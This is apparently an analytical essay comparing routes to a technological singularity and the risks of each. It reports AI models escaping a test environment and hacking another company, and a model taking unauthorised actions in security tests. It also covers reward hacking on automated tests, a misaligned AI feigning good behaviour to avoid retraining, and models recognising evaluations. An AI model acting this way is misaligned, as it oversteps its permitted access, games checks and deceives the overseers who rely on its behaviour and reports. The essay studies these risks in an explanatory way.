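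A formal proof can at least help with the next one. Axiom has also formalised a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, and *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the result as a library that researchers and AI agents can import into new proofs. Companies and universities have built on their own past work in this way for centuries, and agents can do it within hours. But each new result still has to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder.

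## Whether a route needs anyone to intend a singularity

People can help bring about a singularity while working towards something else. For example, mathematicians build libraries of formal proofs to check mathematics, but AI systems that do research can use the same libraries.

Intention could matter in several ways. A singularity might happen only if somebody aims at one. It might have to take the form its advocates hope for, in which people live forever or merge with machines. Or its results might have to match the goals of whoever brings it about. These claims are independent, so an argument against one doesn't refute the others. For example, a company could build an AI system that outthinks its staff even if nobody wanted to merge with a machine.

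### Contributing without knowing it

Vinge noted in 1993 that most developers of intelligence amplification did not realise they were working on it. Several of his examples, such as artificial limbs that connect to nerves and software that helps groups work together, had ordinary commercial uses. In 2010 he estimated that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on the routes on his list, many without knowing they were part of the enterprise.

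He had not surveyed these researchers, and the claim is hard to test because almost any work helps technology in some way, as copper mining does for computers. A more informative test is whether a route would have been much slower or more expensive without the contribution. Graphics chips made for video games clearly pass that test for AI.

To rotate an object on the screen, a game multiplies each corner's coordinates by a grid of numbers called a matrix. With a four-by-four matrix this takes 16 multiplications per corner, and the chip can process many corners at the same time. A neural network does the same kind of arithmetic with much larger matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications for each item it processes, and these can also run at the same time. Chip designers had spent years making such arithmetic fast because players wanted more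 realistic pictures.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton spent five to six days training a neural network to recognise objects in photographs, using two gaming cards. They entered a combination of several such networks in that year's ImageNet contest. Their entry's five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. The result persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks. Gaming remained the largest business of Nvidia, which made the cards' chips, for most of the following decade, so players paid for much of the development of the hardware that AI now runs on.

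The players supplied only a component, and somebody else had to decide to use it for AI. Krizhevsky and colleagues made that decision, but their goal was better image recognition. A technology can advance far through a series of limited aims like this one.

A self-improvement loop can also run without anyone aiming at a singularity. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam gives the example of Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next generation. Intel wanted to sell chips, and its loop helped to produce steady doublings in computing power. Each doubling took roughly the same time, so the loop did not set off an explosion.

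### Small steps and deliberate programmes

Personal devices and networks can advance without anyone planning far ahead, because each improvement only has to attract buyers. Digital Gaia could grow the same way, as manufacturers put a chip in one product to save water and in another to save electricity. Small commercial steps can probably produce all the hardware for these routes, but they seem unlikely to lead to superhuman intelligence unless AI supplies most of that intelligence.

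Brain emulation, by contrast, may need a deliberate project. Laboratories are making the methods cheaper by mapping animal brains and pieces of human tissue for scientific and medical reasons. But if the first human connectome costs anything like Schons's $100 billion, a company could not recover that by selling emulations of separate parts of the brain, because a partial emulation couldn't do part of a researcher's work. Someone would have to choose the project, raise the money and see it through. They might do it to study dementia, though, so even a deliberate programme need not aim at a singularity.

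Genetic selection needs some deliberate steps. Parents already pay to screen embryos for disease, and fertility clinics want lab-made eggs for patients who have none of their own. Meeting these demands could produce most of the technology for iterated embryo selection, but no clinic would carry out ten rounds of selection for intelligence as a by-product of treating infertility. Similarly, medical funding supports implants that help paralysed people, but putting implants in healthy researchers would be a separate decision.

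AI companies now openly pursue AI that improves itself, although such self-improvement began as a by-product of programming. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that much of the loop still tightens in this way. At the start of 2026, the company's median researcher by use of AI agents relied on them only modestly. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. Researchers asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. The researchers had experiments to run, and they would have had good reason to use the agents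 even if their employer had no interest in self-improvement.

Some AI companies do have an interest in automating AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk seems the keenest to continue. He said in March that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company xAI improves its Grok models. Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning it could do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

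OpenAI and Anthropic are more guarded about full self-improvement. Anthropic describes it as "not inevitable" and warns that it could make losing control of AI more likely. OpenAI says the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge ideas and decide when to scale up or pause, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. A company could complete the loop by handing over those decisions on purpose, or it could happen gradually if managers approved the agents' proposals so routinely that their approval no longer made any difference. Vinge expected that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers involved, who would protest that they had been "just tweaking some parameters". On this evidence, the AI route doesn't need anyone to intend a singularity,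 but companies that do intend one will probably get there sooner.

### Sterling's missing business model

The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling argued in a piece for the website Edge (2013) that nobody who mattered wanted a singularity. He wrote that it had no business model and that no major power group was interested in provoking it. Google had just hired Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known advocate, as an engineer, but Sterling considered Google a firmly commercial company that would never finance an event in which superhuman intelligence abruptly ended the human era.

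About a year later, Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build general AI. Other companies have since stated such aims more openly. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list three main goals for OpenAI: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Zuckerberg has promised people a personal superintelligence. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman said on a podcast in July, "We’re now, like, in the singularity", and added that he had been waiting for it all his life.

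Investors have put enormous sums into these ambitions. They valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Governments are interested too. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that the Trump administration is setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence".

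Sterling was therefore wrong about who would want a singularity and who would pay for the attempt. He seems to have imagined a company financing the whole event at once. In practice, customers pay for coding agents and assistants, and investors fund the next model hoping to sell more of them, so each step has a business model regardless of what the last one leads to.

He may have been right that no large company wants to end the human era. Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic kept working on self-improvement, and the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) the day before the shares began trading. A company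 can have serious doubts about where the work leads and still finance it.

Executives also have an interest in making a singularity sound close. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. He describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents could build the software for a study, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and at abandoning failed approaches. Altman's remark is weak evidence that a singularity has begun, but much better evidence of what he wants, which was the subject of Sterling's argument.

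### What advocates hoped for

Vinge's "most extravagant hopes" in 1993 were that humans would become their own successors, that people who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, that progress would continue through a golden age, and that lives could last as long as the universe allowed. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with their machines and that the singularity would come in 2045. Other enthusiasts have wanted to upload their minds into computers. Altman and Pachocki emphasise prosperity that everyone shares.

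Vinge said in 2010 that such human-centred possibilities were only part of the range. The table shows what each route would give people by itself, excluding anything a superhuman intelligence might later invent for them.

| Route | Much longer life | Uploading | Merging with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, including teams of agents | No | No | No |
| Whole brain emulation | For a copy at most | If the makers scan one person's brain in enough detail | No |
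| Genetic selection | No | No | No |
| Brain implants | No | No | Yes |
| Personal devices | No | No | Loosely |
| Networks of people | No | No | Loosely |
| Digital Gaia | No | No | No |

AI, genetic selection and Digital Gaia fulfil none of these hopes. Choosing among embryos would not lengthen the parents' own lives. Companies could create superhuman AI while people went on ageing and dying as before.

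Abundance doesn't fit in the table because it depends less on the route. Any superhuman intelligence that did useful research would probably make many goods cheaper, but its owners could keep most of the gains. Abundance can also come without a singularity. Sterling thought people were getting what Vinge had called "a glut of technical riches".

Even emulation might disappoint people who hope to upload themselves. Scanning a brain by slicing it up would kill anyone still alive, and Naam notes that the best scanners that leave the brain intact can't distinguish anything smaller than about 10,000 neurons. An emulation might remember being the person, but no scan could show whether that person had survived. And if the first human emulation is generic, as Schons expects, it won't be an upload of any particular person.

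Later uploads might not stay human for long. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross (2011) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared a human mind in a world of fast software to someone in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Moravec expected economic pressure to strip away the simulated body and much of the person's way of thinking. In *Stross on Singularity*, Hanson (2011) agreed that unmodified uploads would probably not be competitive in the long run, but pointed out that this leaves open how long nearly unmodified ones would dominate first, which could matter a great deal to the people concerned.

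Vinge saw a similar problem with immortality. He thought a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had been.

### Machines without aims of their own

A superhuman AI could later satisfy some of these hopes by developing better medicine or gentler ways of scanning a brain, depending on how it used its abilities. Stross thought people would build only obedient machines, leaving out inconvenient features of human intelligence such as the need for sleep, laziness and "motivations of its own". Nobody, for example, wants a self-driving car to argue about the destination. He expected "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain" and saw a risk of disaster only if people had self-destructive impulses.

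Stross also described an idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder, in which an AI's sense of self is centred on the person it serves. Such an AI would treat that person's needs as its own and have no more reason to attack its owner than people have to attack themselves. Naam made a similar case about incentives and added the ethical argument that switching off a sentient machine might be murder. He doubted any investor would want to deal with that.

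Commercial practice since then partly supports them, because companies sell AI as an assistant that carries out its users' wishes. But a rebellious machine could appear even if nobody wanted one. One of Stross's readers also replied that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a machine with its own aims tomorrow if they could. If building one became cheap, a single enthusiast could do it.

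Hanson made a better objection, writing that most thoughtful advocates of the singularity would agree that designers will try to make AI helpful and leave out human failings. But this has little bearing on when AI will arrive or how fast it will improve. A self-improvement loop needs AI that is good at research, and a system can be good at research without wanting anything for itself.

Stross's argument also leaves out the harm an AI system can do while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News, the models had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data they needed to complete the test. OpenAI had set the test, so the models could do something OpenAI didn't want without having a will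 of their own, and without anyone having a self-destructive impulse.

The argument does not apply to emulation. A faithful copy of a person would have that person's motives, so its makers would not have to decide whether to give it any.

### Whether results follow the makers' values

In his 1998 comments on Vinge's essay, Bostrom made a more careful version of the claim that people will get what they want. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligences, so they should be able to influence what those minds value. The minds will then be able to use advanced technology to reshape the world to suit their values. Working out what the creators will value might therefore be enough to predict what follows a singularity, unless they make a serious mistake.

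Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could devote itself to producing as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did. He thought the tendency to rebel and choose a worthier purpose was at most a fact about human psychology, so not every sufficiently intelligent being would have it.

The claim depends heavily on its exception for serious mistakes. If every unwanted result counts as one, the claim is true by definition and useless as a forecast. It is useful only if such mistakes are rare, and current methods of training AI give little reason to expect that. Developers reward behaviour that scores well on a measure that may not match what they want.

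Suppose a model attempts 1,000 programming problems and gets a reward for each program that passes an automatic test. It solves 300 problems properly and tricks the test on another 50, so 14% of the rewards go to cheating. Its developers then set 1,000 harder problems. The model solves only 20 properly but still tricks the test on 50, so 71% of the rewards now go to cheating. The developers still want to prevent cheating, but their training now mostly reinforces it.

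OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely while keeping AI aligned. Bostrom also came to take the problem more seriously, and much of his 2014 book is about how hard it would be to give a superintelligence the right goals.

Even creators who made no mistake might not foresee the result. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that maximises pleasure. Its makers could know its goal exactly and still be unable to work out which arrangement of the universe would contain the most pleasure.

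Competition may prevent the makers of superintelligences from choosing the outcome. In 1998 Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent superintelligences competing with one another, but if there are, the outcome depends on which of them gain influence. Vinge argued in 1993 that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. Altman and Pachocki describe the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape".

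Something similar can happen inside a single company. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, Astra-class models received 59% less computing power in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers quickly moved the freed computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction still served its purpose, since it applied to one model with particular risks, but it hardly reduced the total amount of this work. OpenAI concludes that people discussing how to pace AI need to consider where the computing power goes next.

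Bostrom's claim also depends on there being identifiable creators whose values could decide the outcome. An AI company comes closest to being such a creator. In brain emulation, the scanned person's values would matter more than the engineers'. Parents who select an embryo for intelligence do not select its opinions, and an exceptionally intelligent child may reject its parents' values. Digital Gaia would come from thousands of manufacturers of valves, batteries and phones, who share no view of what a superhuman intelligence should want. The makers' values would therefore be least useful for predicting the outcome on the routes that need the least intention.

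## How the number of routes affects the odds, and how one route feeds another

Stopping one company, or even one whole technology, might not prevent a singularity if several others could also cause it. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge gave the existence of several possible means as a reason to be confident that it would happen. By 2010 he considered the broad range of projects one of the strongest arguments that it would. Bostrom likewise wrote in his 2014 book that if one path is blocked, progress can continue along another.

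One reader discussing the book in *SRG 4* objected that the routes are few and not independent. The reader thought that organisations and enhanced brains would soon reach their limits, leaving only AI and brain emulation. If the routes depend on each other, having several of them raises the odds much less than it seems to.

### Four routes at 20% each

Suppose, for illustration, that each of four routes has a 20% chance of producing superhuman intelligence by some date. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.8^4, or 41%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. If the routes either all succeed or all fail, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single route.

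The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose all four routes depend on one shared condition that has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, each route has an independent 40% chance of success. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^4), or about 44%.

| Number of routes | Independent | One shared condition | Stand or fall together |
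|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% | 20% |
| 8 | 83% | 49% | 20% |

If every route depends on the same condition, and that condition has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that at least one route succeeds can't exceed 50%, however many routes there are. After the first few routes, finding out whether the condition holds is more useful than thinking of another.

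When routes share a condition, each failure also lowers the odds for the routes that remain. If four routes share a condition and three fail, the chance that the condition holds falls from 50% to 18%, and the last route's chance of success falls from 20% to 7%. If the routes were independent, the last one would still have a 20% chance.

The example favors Vinge's argument because it gives every route the same chance. If AI had a 50% chance and three other independent routes had 5% each, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 57%, only 7 points more than for AI alone. These odds are probably closer to the situation in December 2026, when AI is far ahead of the other routes. The argument was stronger in 1993, when Vinge thought intelligence amplification might well be easier than AI.

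### What all the routes depend on

Every route on Vinge's 1993 list except biology depends on better computer hardware. He added in notes from 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), that biology also depends on it indirectly. Embryo selection is an example, because researchers need computers to compare hundreds of thousands of genomes.

Inadequate hardware was a more serious concern then than it is now. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years, but a minority suspected the computers of the time might be ten orders of magnitude short. The fastest of those managed roughly 10^11 calculations a second, so the minority's view implies about 10^21 for a brain. By Schons's conversion, matching that would take about 2 million GPUs, fewer than Nvidia sells in a year.

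Hardware progress could still stop for economic reasons. In the scenario described in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), large software projects keep failing, so nobody can make good use of faster chips. Demand falls, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow further improvement. Materials research then stagnates too, partly because it lacks new computers. So far, AI has instead greatly increased the demand for chips, but a collapse in AI spending could start the same chain of events. That would also slow brain emulation, which needs the same hardware.

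Every route also depends on the returns to research. *Against the singularity hypothesis* compares looking for ideas to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the US. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

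Over those 43 years of semiconductor research, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, which matches the high gain that Forethought uses for chip technology. The same history supports both Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find and Forethought's claim that a chip loop could accelerate. Research effort had to grow by about 7% a year to sustain that pace, which a human workforce can't do indefinitely.

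A third condition is that extra intelligence must be valuable. If experiments, raw materials or slow institutions set the pace of progress, they would hold back emulated researchers, genetically enhanced researchers and AI systems alike. An online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper argues that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion.

Naam gives the example of computational chemistry, which now has trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s but still can't model most molecules exactly. He included protein folding among the field's hard problems, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods could, by learning from known structures instead of calculating the physics. Better methods can sometimes get around a problem that more computing power can't solve directly. But drugs still have to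 be tested on patients, so some bottlenecks will probably remain whichever route comes first.

Finally, research needs a stable society. Vinge called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, so his prediction assumes that we avoid catastrophes such as war and environmental disaster. In 2007 he thought a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War was very plausible, and that environmental stress could make such a stand-off deadly for civilisation.

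Slow routes are exposed for longer to disasters that could stop research. If such a disaster has a 1% chance each year, a five-year project has a 95% chance of avoiding one. Iterated embryo selection, which might need 30 years to produce working researchers, has only a 74% chance. But a war that destroyed a few chip factories could set back AI and emulation by years without doing much harm to fertility clinics.

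### Which objections defeat which routes

Many well-known objections to a singularity apply to only one or two routes. The table shows which routes each objection would affect if it were correct.

| Objection | Routes it threatens |
|---|---|
| Human thought is not computation (Penrose) | AI, teams of agents, emulation, Digital Gaia |
| Programs don't understand anything (Searle) | None, if only performance matters |
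| Scientists have too little data on living neurons | Emulation |
| The brain can't use more bandwidth | Implants |
| Children take decades to grow up | Genetic selection, which it delays |
| Large software projects become unmanageable | AI, teams of agents, Digital Gaia and, to some extent, emulation |
| Research has diminishing returns | All, which it slows |
| Growth always meets resistance | All, which it slows |

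The physicist Roger Penrose based his objection on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. Any consistent set of formal rules that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Gödel showed how to construct such a statement. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician must be doing something that no computer following those rules can do. But the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and a mathematician couldn't be sure of that for rules as complicated as those of a whole brain. AI systems already find original proofs, so they can do at least some of a mathematician's work without whatever Penrose thinks they lack.

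The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He may be right, but a chip would work equally well whether or not the program that designed it understood anything.

Neither Penrose's argument nor Searle's is a reason to doubt that biology could improve the human intellect, which was one of the routes to a singularity that Vinge listed. Vinge therefore overstated the importance of these arguments when he wrote in 1993 that there might never be a singularity if Penrose or Searle were right.

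Naam's doubts about brain models apply only to emulation, because AI systems don't have to work like a brain. The simulation he examined had none of the receptors that drugs act on. It also left out glial cells, which support neurons and seem to affect thinking, and the electric fields through which neurons can influence each other without a synapse. He points out that even an amoeba, which is simpler than a neuron, hunts and remembers where it found food. He still believes emulation is possible, but he expects the first emulated people to have faults, perhaps resembling mental illness.

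The broadest objection came from one of the writers who commented on Vinge's essay in 1998: "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". This is a point about equations. Suppose that a level of intelligence A starts at 1 and grows according to

dA/dt = A²

It becomes infinite at time 1. With a small amount of resistance, the equation might be

dA/dt = A² − 0.01A³

Growth then stops as A approaches 100. In practice, the resistance would come from breakdowns, power failures and the hostility of people left behind. Such resistance is a good argument against infinite growth, which Vinge did not predict. But if A = 1 is the human level, the equation with resistance still leads to superhuman intelligence. Diminishing returns would also allow superhuman intelligence unless they stopped growth below the human level.

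### How progress on one route helps another

Shared conditions make the routes more likely to fail together, but the routes can also help each other succeed. Even if AI never becomes superhuman, it might make brain emulation possible by tracing neurons cheaply.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that AI and emulation each have a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that AI falls short but becomes good enough to double emulation's chance to 40%. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 46%.

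AI already helps several other routes. Google's PATHFINDER greatly reduces the human work of mapping a brain. In genetics, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, released in 2025, predicts how changes to DNA affect gene activity. Such predictions could help with one of the main problems in gene editing, finding the variants that actually cause a difference, but children would still take just as long to grow up.

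Brain research might help AI in return. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom described "neuromorphic" AI, which would borrow some of the brain's principles without copying all of its biology. He thought emulation research would probably lead to AI of this kind before it produced even a crude emulation, so he expected AI to arrive first even if emulation made rapid progress. AI has since taken the lead without much of this help. Although the brain originally inspired neural networks, today's leading models draw little on connectomes.

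Enhanced people could speed up every route, though not before the 2050s if they came from selected embryos. Bostrom expected better networks and organisations to help sooner, because they improve continually. Engineers already use AI assistants to build new models, so intelligence amplification and AI reinforce each other, as Vinge expected. For now, most of the help between routes comes from AI, so a setback in AI would slow the others too.

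### Whether every route ends in machine intelligence

Bostrom argued that several paths need not lead to several destinations. He reasoned that machines could become far more intelligent than any biologically enhanced brain, and that whoever becomes more intelligent first will be better at computer science and so bring superhuman machines closer.

The physical case for the higher limits is strong. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second. A signal would take about a second to cross a brain 100 metres wide, while an optical fibre would carry it that far in half a microsecond. Engineers can therefore make a computer much larger with far less delay than a brain of the same size would have.

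But a higher ceiling does not guarantee that anyone will reach it. Enhanced people might understand the risks of AI better and decide not to build it, or progress in AI might stall at obstacles that extra intelligence can't overcome. Bostrom's argument shows where competition would probably lead if nobody stopped it.

The conclusion is also easier to defend if "machine" is defined broadly. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, points out that in a future dominated by AI, brain emulations could hold power, or humans could even have gradually upgraded themselves until most of their intelligence was artificial. If all of these count as machine intelligence, nearly every route leads to it, but we can infer little from the conclusion about what the resulting minds would be like.

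If emulation came first, it could lead to a second transition, from emulated humans to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, another reading guide to Bostrom's book, notes that this transition should be less explosive than one that starts with ordinary humans, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast.

Convergence also weakens the argument from many routes if the question is whether *machines* will become superhuman. All the routes would then share their last step, so a sound objection to machine intelligence would apply to every one of them. Enhanced people could still cause a singularity in Vinge's sense, but they would not lead to the machines that Bostrom expects.

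### A Cambrian explosion of minds

In 2010 Vinge asked what would happen if most or all of the routes succeeded. He had once thought the best comparison for a singularity was the rise of humans among the animals, but had come to think the Cambrian explosion might be closer. In that explosion, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared within some millions of years. Vinge thought the coming era could bring as much variety in decades.

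These comparisons suggest different outcomes. Our species came to dominate the planet, and every other human species died out. The Cambrian explosion produced many kinds of animals, and the descendants of several still live alongside one another. Vinge didn't claim to know which would happen, but he considered it a major question whether the first minds to arrive would block the others.

A superhuman AI that arrived 20 years before the first human emulation would have had time for dozens of rounds of improvement, and could probably either prevent emulation or speed it up. Minds from different routes would be more likely to develop side by side if they arrived at about the same time, or if improvement was slow. Because AI is so far ahead, variety seems more likely to come from different AI systems than from different routes.

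Vinge expected AIs to drive the transformation and surpass human abilities with shocking suddenness, according to *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Stewart Brand's summary of the 2007 talk. That would leave little time for a wide variety of minds to develop, unless the AIs created it themselves.

### Blocking one route while others remain open

Vinge argued in 1993 that even if every government feared the singularity, banning advances in automation would only ensure that somebody else made them first. A ban that everyone obeyed would still leave other routes open.

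In the example with four equal routes, banning one would lower the chance that at least one succeeds from 59% to 49% if the routes were independent, and from 44% to 39% if they shared a condition. If they all succeeded or failed together, a ban would have no effect. If one of the routes with a shared condition failed instead of being banned, the chance that at least one of the other three succeeds would fall to 29%, because a failure, unlike a ban, would be evidence that the condition did not hold.

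Banning the leading route would lower the odds much more than banning a minor one. If AI had a 50% chance and the three other routes had 5% each, banning AI would lower the total from 57% to 14%, while banning one of the others would lower it only to 55%. An AI ban could lower the total further if it covered AI tools that the other routes rely on, such as software for tracing neurons. Some money and talent would move to the remaining routes, but probably less than moves between projects within one company, since an AI engineer can't quickly become an embryologist.

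Restricting something that several routes need would slow them all. Limits on advanced chips, for example, would slow AI, teams of agents and brain emulation, but would hardly affect embryo selection, which needs far less computing power.

If Bostrom is right about convergence, a ban on AI would also get harder to maintain as other routes advanced. Genetically enhanced researchers in the 2050s might find superhuman AI much easier to build than today's researchers do, and might need fewer chips. The ban would last only if they had better reasons to keep it, or if enforcement improved as quickly as their abilities.

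## How outcomes for humanity differ by route

Banning one route would affect both the chance that superhuman minds arrived and which kind arrived first. Which kind came first could matter a great deal to people alive at the time. A company's AI might become more capable than its staff within a year, whereas people would have about two decades to get to know a generation of genetically enhanced children.

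The table compares the routes by how much warning people would get, who would hold power, whose values would guide the superhuman minds, what part existing people would play, and whether anyone could undo a mistake. The entries are judgements, and they assume that each route produces superhuman intelligence mostly by itself. If an implant or a pair of glasses relies mostly on an AI model for its intelligence, the entries for AI apply instead.

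| Route | Warning | Who holds power | Whose values | Part for existing people | Undoing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, including teams of agents | Months to years, much of it visible only inside companies | Owners of chips and models, or the AI itself | The developers' and users', if training works | None guaranteed | Possible early on, perhaps impossible later |
| Whole brain emulation | Years, as animal emulations come first | Owners of computers and brain scans | Those of the people scanned | A few continue as copies, if copies count | Technically easy, but it may mean ending a person |
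| Genetic selection | Two decades or more | Enhanced people and whoever can afford to have them | The enhanced people's own | Parents, teachers and colleagues | Very slow |
| Brain implants | Years | Users and the companies that support the devices | The users' | Those who have surgery | Possible for many devices, with medical risks |
| Personal devices | Long, but with no clear alarm | Companies that run the services | A mixture of the users' and the companies' | Nearly everyone | Easy for one person, hard for a society |
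| Networks of people | Long, but with no clear alarm | Whoever sets the network's rules | A mixture of the members' | Nearly everyone | Possible while members can leave |
| Digital Gaia | Years of installation, with no clear alarm | Many device makers, or nobody | Nobody's in particular | Users, mostly without noticing | Hard once essential services depend on it |

### How much warning people would get

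A warning helps only if it reaches people who can still change course. On 5 November 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Training a leading model takes about three months, so a company could have trained a successor in the 16 weeks before the public heard. METR reports that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about the evidence, so even insiders may not have recognised the warning.

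A slower intelligence explosion would be easier to see. If progress depended on new chip factories, it would take years, and the factories would be visible in satellite images.

Researchers would probably emulate a fly and a mouse before a human, which should give people time to prepare. But a large population of human emulations could soon follow the first. Schons estimates that one emulation needs about 20,000 GPUs, so a company that had already bought 2 million for AI could run 100 copies almost immediately.

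If the route is personal devices and networks, people might notice every new product and still miss the larger change, because each product would look like a small improvement on the last. Genetic selection would be the easiest route to notice early, since enhanced children would do unusually well at school long before any of them led scientific research.

### AI with goals that nobody chose

Vinge thought Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, just as humans are not the tools of rabbits. People have destroyed the habitats of many animals to build farms and cities, mostly without wishing to harm the animals.

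An AI system could do the same to people if its training gave it a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Money, computers and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system would have a reason to seek them. It would also have a reason to behave well while its makers could still retrain it. If it helped train its successors, it might pass its goal on to systems its makers understood even less.

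Like the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, an Anthropic model has done things nobody wanted while carrying out a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on publicly released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. These actions were far from catastrophic, but the same disregard for limits would be much more dangerous in a system that ran most of a company's research.

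Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. The company believes that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment existed, however, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. The company had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

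Three METR staff members checked this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

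The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. The finding is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but worrying about later ones, because the protection comes from the models' limited ability, which a self-improvement loop would remove.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that tests would expose such a goal 80% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. A model that passes then has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model usually notices that it is being tested and behaves well, the tests might expose it only 20% of the time, and passing would lower the chance only from 10% to 8.2%.

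Nobody knows the real detection rates. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI might undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

If alignment worked, superhuman AI could be the most benign route, because its makers would not have to copy human greed or impatience. Vinge imagined a willing servant a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He called this a wonderful dream, but said one of his wishes might be to become such a being.

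### Which loop comes first and who gains power

An obedient AI would give power to whoever instructed it. Forethought argues that who that would be depends on whether software, chip design or chip production drives the growth.

A software explosion needs only chips that already exist, so it would favour whoever owned the most chips and had the best algorithms at the start. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity and most of the leading developers. Power could become concentrated in one country or even one company, whose leaders might use their AI to stage a coup.

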